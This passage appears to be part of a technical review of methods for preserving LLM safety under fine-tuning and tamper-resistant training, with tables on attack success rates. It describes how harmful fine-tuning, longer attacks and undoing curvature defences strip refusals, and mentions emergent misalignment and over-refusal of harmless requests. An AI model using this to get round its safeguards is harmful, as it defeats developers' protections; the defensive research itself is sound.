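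In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared several of these tools as a fine-tuning service would use them. They taught Llama-2-7B to refuse, then trained it on a customer's task. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate, then the share of new-task problems the model solved.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Mathematics, with 10% harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
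| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 46.4% / 20.7% | 76.7% / 22.4% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 8.7% / 8.5% | not tested |
| Hidden-state matching | 2.7% / 20.4% | 4.3% / 18.9% | 2.7% / 20.4% |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% / 22.6% | 0.4% / 20.7% | 16.6% / 20.6% |
| Replay with stored predictions | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.5% / 18.9% | 2.3% / 20.8% |

(Hidden-state matching penalizes changes in the model's last layer of internal activity on the new data. Projection and replay both use stored safety examples.)

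EWC prevented only a third of the damage from training on mathematics. In programming, it kept the model fairly safe, but the model learned less than half of what it would have learned otherwise. Hidden-state matching looks much better when little of the data is harmful. Its attack success rate hardly changed when a tenth of the data were harmful, but jumped to 55.6% when a fifth were. With replay of stored predictions, the rate stayed at 4.8% even when 30% of the data were harmful.

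### Why a penalty can keep a task and lose safety

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
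|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Random fifth of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Fifth with mid-sized gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The KL penalty did almost nothing for safety. EWC halved the rate on Qwen2.5 and did little for the other two. (Bach and colleagues write that EWC made Llama less safe. That is true on a second set of attacks, where the rate was 31.0% against 27.8% for ordinary training, but not of the averages above.)

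Yet the KL penalty did preserve skills. After the medical stage, Qwen2.5 solved 70.8% of mathematics problems with the penalty and 55.3% without it. The protection presumably carried over to mathematics because answering medical questions has more in common with solving mathematics problems than with refusing.

EWC has a similar weakness, since F_i measures a weight's importance only for the data used to compute it. Bach and colleagues argue that EWC therefore protects the weights that matter for tasks but not those that matter for alignment. This can't be the full explanation, because Alssum and colleagues applied EWC with safety training as the earlier task, and nearly half of the attacks still succeeded after training on mathematics. EWC also ignores interactions between weights. Importance scores computed before fine-tuning may also be out of date by the end, since the curvature for refusals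 can rise sharply during fine-tuning.

Safety may also be lost more suddenly than skills. Bach and colleagues build on a 2024 finding that aligned models sit in a "safety basin", a region where random changes to the weights hardly affect refusal. Refusal collapses at the edge of the basin, whereas general ability declines gradually with distance. In the one-weight example, suppose the model refuses whenever θ is below 0.3. A penalty of k = 1 halves the movement, but the weight ends at 0.5 and the model no longer refuses. With k = 3, the weight ends at 0.25 and the model still refuses. The penalty depends on how far the weights move, not on where the edge is, so a setting that preserves half of a skill may not preserve any refusals.

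### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

The bottom row of the table comes from a method with no penalty at all. Bach and colleagues measured the length of the gradient that each new example produces:

G_i = ‖∇L(x_i, y_i; θ)‖

Researchers first trained models on 3,000 of 15,000 harmless instructions, chosen in different ways. The attack success rate against Llama rose from 3.2% to 15.1% when they chose the examples with the largest gradients, 9.8% when they chose at random, and 4.9% when they chose examples with gradients near the median. The three methods ranked in the same order for Qwen2.5. In a later comparison, choosing the smallest gradients was even safer, but it lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The full method discards examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch, then keeps the 20% of the batch with gradients closest to the median.

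Part of the benefit comes from training on less data, as the row for a random fifth shows. Limiting the size of each update without removing any examples lowered the rate on Qwen2.5 only from 36.7% to 31.2%, so the choice of examples matters as well as the size of each update.

The examples with large gradients are unremarkable in content. Many are classification tasks or questions with brief answers, and their answers average 11.5 tokens, against 54.6 for the middle group. Chat models usually write at length, so they assign low probability to such short answers. This fits what Qi and colleagues suspect, that training on data without the usual polite opening disturbs the first tokens of refusals. It also doesn't necessarily conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that examples opposed to safety do no more damage than random ones, because they sorted examples by the gradient's direction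 rather than its size.

Selecting examples by gradient size requires no safety data, but it lengthened training by about half. Bach and colleagues tested it only on harmless datasets. An example of harmful compliance could well have a mid-sized gradient, in which case the filter would keep it.

### Replay

Replay mixes earlier data into the new. If a fraction r of the training examples are safety examples, training in effect minimizes

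L_new + λ L_safety, where λ = r/(1 − r)

A safety-data fraction r of 0.1 gives λ = 0.11, and 0.3 gives 0.43. In the one-weight model, these values would give little protection. Replacing k with λ leaves the weight at 1 − r, so with a tenth of the data devoted to safety, the weight would still move 90% of the way to its new-task value. Real models do far better because harmful requests and mathematics problems are different inputs, and a large network can learn a suitable response to each.

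Developers rarely publish their safety data, so outsiders who want to replay it need a substitute. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) created one by prompting the model itself to write safety-related requests and then answer them. They removed requests that were repetitive, garbled or off-topic, used a separate safety classifier to find unsafe answers, and had those rewritten as safe ones. With r = 0.1, they then trained four models on each of five ordinary tasks. The average share of harmful answers was as follows:

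| Model | No replay | Self-generated replay |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 13.68% |

Accuracy on the new task usually changed by less than a point, although Mistral lost nine points on a pronoun test. Of the four models, only OLMo 2 has public original safety data, and replaying those data gave a harmful share of 0.60%, about the same as replaying the generated data. Public safety datasets were a riskier substitute, and one of them raised Llama 3's harmful share to 31.60%, five times the rate with no replay.

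Much of Llama 3's gain came from learning new behaviour rather than retaining old behaviour. Replaying its unedited answers gave 5.91%, barely better than replaying none. Dropping the unsafe answers lowered the figure to 4.99%, and only rewriting them lowered it to 0.58%.

More replay sometimes made the model less safe. After mathematics training, Llama 3's share of harmful answers on one difficult test rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as r approached 0.3. Fang and colleagues attribute this to noise from the extra data. Their theoretical bound on the loss of safety shrinks as λ grows, so it doesn't predict this increase. Perhaps there were too few rewritten answers, since fewer than a tenth of the generated answers were unsafe to begin with, and the larger mixtures had to use more unedited ones.

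Replay can mean training on written refusals or keeping the model's predictions where they were. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated the two. They trained two chat models on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another, adding the same 500 replay examples to each task's 5,000 (r ≈ 0.09). Of the 500, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless but suspicious-sounding requests with helpful answers. The loss was

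L = L_new + β L_replay + α (average squared difference in logits)

Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The method compares the model's logits on the replay examples with those of the original model. Setting β = 1 trains the model on the written answers, and setting α = 1 keeps its predictions close to the original model's. The table shows attack success first, then the share of difficult harmless requests that the model refused.

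| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% / 13.0% | 5.8% / 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% / 3.9% | 38.3% / 11.1% |
| Written answers only | 1.0% / 66.4% | 1.2% / 77.2% |
| Matching only | 46.7% / 18.1% | 4.9% / 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% / 60.5% | 1.4% / 72.3% |

Matching kept each model close to its original behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused most of the difficult harmless ones. Training on written answers made both models much safer than they had been, but they also refused more. On an easier set of harmless requests, it raised Llama's refusals from 4.8% to 24.9%, while matching left them at 4.5%. Scores on the three new tasks were nearly the same under every method, so those scores don't reveal the differences in refusals. Fang and colleagues emphasize harmful answers and task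 accuracy, which don't measure mistaken refusals either. Making half of the replay examples harmless reduced Mistral's mistaken refusals by 11 to 15 points but increased successful attacks by 1 to 6 points.

Matching logits is closely related to the KL penalty that helped little in Bach and colleagues' experiments. The main difference is that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the change on safety prompts instead of on the new task. This is the most likely reason their method worked, although the tasks and test prompts also differed. Alssum and colleagues' results partly count against this explanation, because their hidden-state matching did well using only the new data.

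Training on written refusals also changed how Llama refused. Suppressing its refusal direction then removed only 6% of refusals, compared with 71% after matching. An attacker might find a different direction that works, but the experiment didn't include a search for one or adversarial fine-tuning of the protected models.

### Projecting the gradient

A replayed example adds a second pull on the weights. Gradient projection uses stored examples to edit the first one. Before each step, it compares the gradient for the new data, g, with the gradient for the stored safety examples, s. If their dot product is negative, the step would make the model worse on safety, and the conflicting part is removed:

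g_new = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

With a gradient g = (3, −4) and a protected direction s = (0, 2), the dot product is −8 and the edited gradient is (3, 0). The model still learns whatever it can from the new data without moving against s. This is guaranteed only for small steps, because curvature can bend the path back towards the protected directions.

Alssum and colleagues used this rule for the projection row in their table. It worked almost perfectly on harmless data, but 16.6% of attacks succeeded when a tenth of the examples were harmful. They attribute this to the direct conflict between the harmful examples and the safety data, which is a known difficulty for projection.

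Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, turned the method round and protected general ability while teaching safety. They computed gradients on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers, built a matrix U whose columns span those gradients at right angles to one another, and removed everything along them from each safety gradient:

g_new = g − U(Uᵀg)

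Unlike the rule above, projection removes the overlap whether it would help or hurt. The tests covered supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, and one followed by the other. After both stages of ordinary safety training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for following instructions fell from 64.3% to 51.9%. With projection, it was 64.0%, and the model resisted harmful requests about as well. Its general knowledge score ended slightly lower with projection, at 70.6% against 72.1%.

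Their headline result is an average gain over the starting model of 42.7% with projection, compared with 34.0% with ordinary safety training. This needs careful interpretation because it averages percentage changes, which gives heavy weight to tests with low starting scores. About 7.5 points of the 8.8-point difference come from one test of factual recall, on which the model scored 3.3% at the start, 0.5% after ordinary safety training and 3.0% with projection.

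The protected directions also went out of date. With preference optimization, recalculating them every five steps gave 3.35% on that factual test, while calculating them only once gave 1.50%, no better than using no projection. Anyone protecting refusal this way would probably have to keep updating the directions too. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the safety they taught survives later fine-tuning.

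SafeLoRA, a 2024 method, projects the weight change after training, using the difference between a model's aligned and base weights. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that it cut Llama's attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but left Mistral's slightly higher than before, at 72.4%. A stricter setting brought Mistral close to its original rate in a single run.

### Stopping narrow training from spreading

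Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Companies that offer fine-tuning would like to prevent this while still letting customers train models for unusual purposes.

Kaczér and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared defences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model on four datasets of subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security, then measured its bad answers both to general questions and to questions on the subject it was trained on. They count bad answers on the training subject as a success for the defence, because these show that the model could still learn what the data taught. They also created an arithmetic task that swaps the meanings of the symbols, so the model has to depart from its habits.

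One defence adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but uses an instruction to misbehave that the developer removes after training. Interleaving is a form of replay that adds ordinary harmless conversations to the training data, here 5% extra. For a selective version, Kaczér and colleagues chose conversations that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals.

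| Defence | Bad answers, general questions | Bad answers, trained subject | Correct on swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| Penalty on internal activity | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| "Evil" direction | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% |
| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% |
| Selective interleaving | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% |

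(The first two columns average the four datasets, and the last averages the three versions of the task with swapped symbols. Each underlying score comes from one run.)

Selective interleaving worked best overall, but 13% of the model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 1% under the KL penalty. Using the "evil" direction stopped the spread slightly better but worked badly with reinforcement learning. A smaller model's accuracy in mathematics stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, instead of rising to 91%.

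The KL penalty worked here, although it failed to protect refusals in Bach and colleagues' experiments. The training data may explain the difference. When the data contain the bad answers, a penalty measured on those data directly resists the harmful change, and for the same reason it slows the learning of anything unfamiliar. The model learned nothing from the swapped arithmetic but did learn to answer questions in Faroese, so it is unclear how much the penalty would hinder ordinary customers.

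Results in this area can also depend on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in response length. When lengths were matched, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Interleaved conversations may also differ in length from the data they are mixed with, so repeating the comparison with matched lengths would make the ranking of defences more reliable.

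### Who has to apply these tools

Only the person running the fine-tuning can apply these methods, as with freezing components or constraining the opening tokens. A company adapting an open-weight model for its own customers has good reason to use them, and self-generated replay requires little beyond the model and a safety classifier. A fine-tuning service can also impose them, since its customers supply the data but can't turn the protection off. However, Alssum and colleagues tested refusal only on datasets that were at most 30% harmful, and a customer could upload a more harmful one.

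An attacker who has the weights can set k to zero, replay no old data and leave the gradient unmodified. A penalty used in earlier training doesn't help much either. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misbehaviour spread after a small amount of further training without the penalty. A safeguard against this attacker has to be in the weights before release, so a developer's own earlier use of replay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) might still help.

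## Training a safeguard against simulated attackers

A developer who releases a model's weights can't control how other people train it, but can prepare it beforehand by simulating attacks they might make. Tamper-resistant training repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Researchers had long trained models against simulated attacks on their inputs, but in this method the simulated attacks change the weights.

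### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which other teams have since tested repeatedly. Its main purpose is to keep a model from using knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking that could help someone build weapons. It starts from an ordinary safeguard, which pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards random values and which fine-tuning could easily remove. It then repeats the following steps 750 times:

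1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, using an attack drawn at random from a set. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure how much the attacked copy has recovered.
3. Measure how well the original, unattacked weights still handle harmless text.
4. Discard the copy and update the original weights to improve both results. This is the outer loop.

The objective has one part for each measurement:

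minimize over θ: λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, E averages over the attacks, and the two λ values set how much each part counts. L_retain is the prediction loss on harmless text plus a penalty for changing the model's internal activity on that text.

The choice of L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, turned out to matter a great deal. An earlier method simply tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss exploded for a few steps and then quickly came back down. They had more success rewarding the attacked copy for high entropy:

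entropy = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

where p_v is the probability that the copy gives to token v. Entropy is highest when every token seems equally likely, so this loss favours weights from which the attacker ends up with a model that is still guessing. By the end of training, the simulated attacker made little headway at any point in its run.

### Why the gradient is approximated

To update the original weights exactly, the developer has to know how a small change in them would alter the result of the whole attack. If the attack is a single step, θ′ = θ − η∇L_att(θ), the chain rule gives

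gradient with respect to θ = (I − ηH) ∇L_TR(θ′)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss and I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Each further step of the attack multiplies in another such matrix. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries. Software can avoid writing the matrix out, but it still has to store or recompute the model's state at every step of the attack.

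TAR leaves these matrices out. It treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, computes the gradient at the attacked copy, and applies it directly to the original. This first-order approximation can be poor. Suppose there is one weight, the attacker's loss is ½(θ − 1)², and η is 0.1. Each step leaves 90% of the remaining distance to 1, so moving the starting point by one unit moves the endpoint of a 64-step attack by only 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.001, while the approximation assumes it moves by a full unit. The gradient still has the right sign in this example, but with billions of weights it can point in the wrong direction.

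### TAR's own tests

Tamirisa and colleagues tested a protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. They added some of these attacks after finding that earlier versions of TAR failed against them. The table gives accuracy on the multiple-choice test WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. RMU is an earlier method that scrambles the model's activity on dangerous text without simulating attacks.

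| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attacks | RMU, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

TAR lowered accuracy on general knowledge by 10.6 points on average. According to the paper, some kinds of fine-tuning not simulated in training, including LoRA-style methods, still defeated the safeguard, and the strength of the defence depends on which attacks the developer simulates. Adding a missing attack to the inner loop can protect against that attack, but an attacker can look for others after release, when the developer can no longer change the weights.

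A second version of TAR, designed to protect refusals, was much less effective. Across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Resistance without a simulated fine-tuning run

Simulating a whole attack takes a lot of computation, so several methods try to get some of the benefit with less. In circuit breaking, the developer records the original model's internal activity on harmful inputs, then trains the model until its new activity on them is at right angles to the old, while keeping its activity on harmless inputs the same. A model that starts a harmful response should then fail to continue it coherently. This method resists prompts designed to get round refusals, but it does not prepare the weights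 for further changes. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, a circuit-broken Llama 3 had an average attack success rate of 84.8% after fine-tuning, higher than that of the model with ordinary refusal training.

Latent adversarial training does simulate an attacker, but one that disturbs the model's internal activity and leaves the weights alone. Writing h for that activity and δ for the disturbance, the developer solves

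min over θ of max over δ of L(θ, h + δ), with δ no larger than a set limit

The inner part takes a few steps to find the disturbance that most disrupts the model's safe behavior, and the outer part trains the model to behave safely despite it. But fine-tuning can change the model's activity in ways that no small disturbance can reproduce.

Self-destructing models let the attacker train but make the training ruinous. Henderson and colleagues proposed in 2023 to look for weights that people could adapt to harmless tasks but that would trap anyone training on harmful ones. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) applies the idea to large language models with a method called SEAM, which sets "gradient traps". It minimizes the cosine between two gradients:

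L_SD = cos(∇L_harmful, ∇L_harmless)

As the first section explained, a small training step on one kind of data changes the loss on another by about −η times the dot product of their gradients, where η is the learning rate. If the gradients for harmful and harmless data point in opposite directions, training on harmful data therefore raises the loss on harmless text. Suppose both gradients have length 2, their cosine is −1, and η is 0.1. One step of harmful training then raises the harmless loss by 0.4, so the attacker's model becomes more compliant but stops working properly. By the same formula, a customer's harmless training would make harmful answers less likely. However, the gradients are exactly opposed only at the released weights, and both change once further training begins.

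Kuo and colleagues later trained their own SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it answered 73.4% of harmful requests, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. This showed little sign of a trap, though the training data, which they chose to match TAR's, may not have suited SEAM.

### When other teams repeated the attacks

TAR's developers claimed that the version Qi and colleagues examined resisted fine-tuning for up to 5,000 steps. The repeated runs described earlier included three of the developers' published attacks on the released biology model, two of which the developers had reported as complete failures. Each attack's best run scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions, close to the original Llama model's accuracy. A later version of the TAR paper describes resistance for hundreds of steps.

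Qi and colleagues also repeated the attacks on RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful requests towards random noise. Its developers had reported that a defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. At two of the attack strengths in the original tests, the most successful of five attack runs left the model about as harmful as an undefended one.

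The re-tests also showed that TAR did more damage than its general-knowledge score suggested. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test, often because the model wrote nonsense. It also garbled answers to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" The protected model was less safe on ordinary harmful requests, answering 18.8% of one set, compared with 4.3% for the original. Qi and colleagues suggest that learning the new safeguard made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training. If so, TAR accidentally weakened the model's safety in the way developers usually worry that customers' fine-tuning will.

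The attacks that Kuo and colleagues reported in May 2026, mentioned earlier, got past several current defences without any training at all.

### Adding the missing attacks

Kuo and colleagues took an approach similar to TAR's and simulated the missing kind of attack during training. Their defence, ART, applies such an attack in an inner loop, then updates the original weights so that the attacked model is less likely to produce harmful answers. On a small Gemma model, ART cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to a model that already had TAR cut the rate from 76% to 55%.

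Preparing for one kind of attack did not help with the other. ART alone left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about as vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning as before, with 76.8% of harmful requests succeeding, compared with 76.6% with no defence. Combining ART with TAR gave the best overall result, but 43.0% of harmful requests still succeeded after fine-tuning, and 67.0% after the attack that involves no training. ART also made the Gemma model with no other defence refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

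Another possibility is that TAR simulates the right kind of attack but stops too soon. Real attackers can train for thousands of steps, and TAR's inner loop ran for 64. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a method called PATCHER, which makes longer simulations affordable by using each one many times. It runs an attack of 300 steps from the current weights θ and records the total change, δ. For the next 1,000 training steps it minimizes

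α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

L_safe is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, and α, set to 0.5, balances the attacked model against the unattacked one. After 1,000 defence steps, PATCHER simulates a new attack, for 15 rounds in all. It takes 300 attack steps per round, whereas running a fresh 300-step attack for each defence step would take 300,000.

The June 2026 paper supports this with a bound on the relative error of the approximate gradient when the real attack lasts T_test steps and the simulated one T_train:

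error ≤ η [ M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train) ] + smaller terms

M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the attacker's and defender's losses, and G limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's. The second term shrinks to zero as the simulation approaches the length of the real attack. The first term remains however long the simulation runs, because it comes from the matrices the approximation leaves out.

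Most of the improvement came as the simulated attack grew from 50 steps to 300, after which the gains levelled off. The bound doesn't explain that pattern, because going from 50 to 300 steps removes only about 13% of the difference in length between the simulated attack and the 2,000-step attacks used in the tests. The paper suggests that beyond some point the simulated and real attacks differ more in their data than in their length.

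The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and attacks in which a fifth of the training examples were harmful. When the attacker's harmful data resembled the data in the simulation, the attacks' success rates on three sets of requests were 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5%, compared with 56.0%, 38.8% and 58.6% after ordinary safety training. With one harmful dataset unlike the simulated data, the rate on the first set was 71.4%, only slightly below the 76.1% after ordinary training. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Training with the simulation took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and defence ran in parallel on separate processors.

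PATCHER also worked against prompt attacks. On three kinds, it did about as well as or better than latent adversarial training, which is designed for such attacks.

TAR did very badly in the same experiments, and the three comparisons of its effect on refusals give conflicting results on whether it helps at all. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after harmful fine-tuning.

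| Test | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 72.5% | 63.9% |
| Kuo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6% | 50.4% |
| *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.0% | 91.2% |

(The attacks, test requests and graders differ, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.)

The second and third teams trained TAR themselves, on different models and data. TAR's two nested loops have many settings to get wrong, and teams that propose a new defence have less reason to tune the old ones. Outside teams will need to test PATCHER's figures in the same way.

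### Preparing for nearby models

A developer can also prepare for later training without simulating any. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from reinforcement learning, which normally maximizes the average reward of the model's answers. Their method, FRPO, maximizes the reward of the worst model that further training might plausibly produce:

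max over π of min over Q of E_Q[r], where KL(Q, π) ≤ ρ

Here π is the model being trained, Q is a later version of it, r is the reward, and ρ limits how far Q's answers may drift from π's on average. (The full objective also has the usual penalty for straying from the starting model.) The inner minimum has an exact solution, so there is no inner loop to run. For each request, the developer instead maximizes

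−λ log E_π[ e^(−r/λ) ]

where a smaller λ prepares for larger drift. This formula gives extra weight to the model's worst answers. Suppose one model earns a reward of 0.8 on every answer to a request, while another earns 1.0 on 80% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.8. With λ = 0.2, the first still scores 0.8 but the second scores only about 0.32, because a small shift in its habits could make the bad answers common. As λ grows, the method turns back into GRPO, the standard algorithm that it modifies.

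Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen chat models for safety with GRPO and FRPO, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or school mathematics. After fine-tuning, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. They learned the mathematics about equally well, so the gain did not come from learning less. In a separate experiment, models trained to about 73% accuracy in mathematics were then trained to write code. The GRPO model's mathematics score fell to 42.3%, while the best FRPO model's fell to 64.5%, and their coding scores were almost the same (62.5% and 62.4%).

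The theory also gives a way to choose λ without trying many values, by dividing the standard deviation of the reward by √(2ρ). Rewards varied roughly ten times as much in mathematics training as in safety training, and the best λ was also ten times as large (2 instead of 0.2).

All of these tests used ordinary fine-tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues justify the limit on drift by showing that, across 48 combinations of fine-tuning settings, models that drifted further lost their helpfulness. That is a reasonable guide to what a customer would do with harmless data, but it doesn't restrict an attacker, since the 2023 attacks drastically changed models' answers to harmful requests and left their general ability intact.

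### The limits of slowing an attacker down

Many tamper-resistant methods aim to make harmful training take longer. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of this approach. The number of training steps needed depends on the distance to weights that do the new task well, the obstacles along the way, and the curvature of the loss. In a pretrained model, the distance is already short. Dead ends from which training can't escape are rare, and finding one on purpose is computationally intractable, so the remaining way to slow training is to change the curvature.

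High curvature slows training because it forces the attacker to take small steps. For example, if the loss has a curvature of 1 along the direction the attacker cares about, a learning rate of 1 would reach the minimum in one step. If the developer adds another direction with a curvature of 10,000, any learning rate above 0.0002 makes the weights overshoot further each time until the model breaks. At a learning rate of 0.0002, each step covers 0.02% of the remaining distance in the attacker's direction, so covering half the distance takes about 3,500 steps.

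Rosati and colleagues built a defence, SpecDef, that sharply raises the curvature without changing the model's outputs. Applying it to a model with 20 billion weights takes less than 15 seconds. When SpecDef was applied strongly enough, harmful training broke the protected Llama model at every learning rate tested. Before any attack, the protected model's scores on general tests were within about a point of the original's.

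They then proved that an attacker who knows what the developer did can undo the defence, using resources that grow in proportion to the size of the model. Strengthening the defence helps the developer little, because the resources the attacker needs grow only with the logarithm of the defence's strength. In a trial on a small model, undoing the defence required about 4 times as many weights. This rose to about 6 times when the defence was ten times stronger, and about 10 times when it was a hundred times stronger. The proof covers defences that work by raising curvature through the weights. Rosati and colleagues extend the conclusion to any method that works by delaying convergence, but the extension relies on their argument against the other two routes, which is based partly on earlier experiments.

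They still see a use for such defences against people who would remove a safeguard by accident, or who have little skill or money. SpecDef currently blocks harmless training as well, which limits its usefulness because being able to adapt a model is a large part of why people download open weights. A version that slowed only harmful training would be more useful, but nobody has built one with a comparable guarantee.

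### Knowledge that stays in the weights

These methods all start with a model that learned dangerous material in pretraining, and try to stop anyone from extracting it. To test whether TAR had removed the material, Qi and colleagues trained a protected model on text that TAR's developers had chosen to preserve, which was not supposed to contain any of the restricted biology. The model's accuracy on dangerous biology still largely recovered. RepNoise lost much of its effect after training on 100 harmless examples. Such data couldn't have taught the models the knowledge they seemed to have lost, so it must have been in the weights throughout.

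The defender then has a much harder task than the attacker, because pretraining has left the model close to many sets of weights that would use the harmful knowledge. A safeguard has to keep the attacker from reaching any of them, even by methods that nobody simulated. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open models will require removing harmful knowledge rather than relying on refusals.

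Rosati and colleagues measured how quickly models relearned dangerous biology, trying up to five learning rates for each model. The table shows the average number of steps needed to reach 60% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions at the fastest rate.

| Model | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 10 |
| Circuit breaking | 23 |
| RepNoise | 30 |
| TAR | 66 |
| Model pretrained on filtered data | 126 |

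At the lowest learning rate, TAR's accuracy was still only 31% after about 500 steps, so a team that tested only that rate would have called the defence a success. The model that lasted longest had no training against attackers; its developers, O'Brien and colleagues, had left the dangerous material out of pretraining. It lasted 126 steps, far fewer than the 10,000 it withstood in their own tests, which used different attacks.

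## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Tamper-resistant training is hard because the dangerous knowledge is already in the weights, so a developer might do better to keep it out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they removed documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon, and repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the number of tokens the same. Any difference between the models should therefore come from the missing documents.

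### How the filter worked

The pretraining data contained about 410 million documents, and analyzing each one closely with a language model would have taken too much computation. The team began with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers related to biological threats. A text search kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was over 90% of them. A small classifier then separated the remaining documents that concerned dangerous biology from those that, for example, only advised people to cover their coughs. Filtering all the data this way took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

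The strong filter used only the keyword list and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of those in pretraining and 9.36% in midtraining. On labelled test documents, the list flagged 98% of those about dangerous biology, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The weak filter used the same list in pretraining and added the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

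Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so ordinary scores would have been misleading. The team dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the team gave the model each question without listing the options together, then checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

| Model | Multiple choice | Options not shown | General ability |
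|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

(Guessing scores 25% on both biology tests. General ability is the average of four standard tests.)

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because test-taking tricks still work on some questions. The unfiltered model was not an expert, because the team stopped training it once it scored about 50% on the full WMDP biology test. It could be harder to filter this knowledge out of a model that would otherwise have learned much more.

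### Ten thousand steps, or 126

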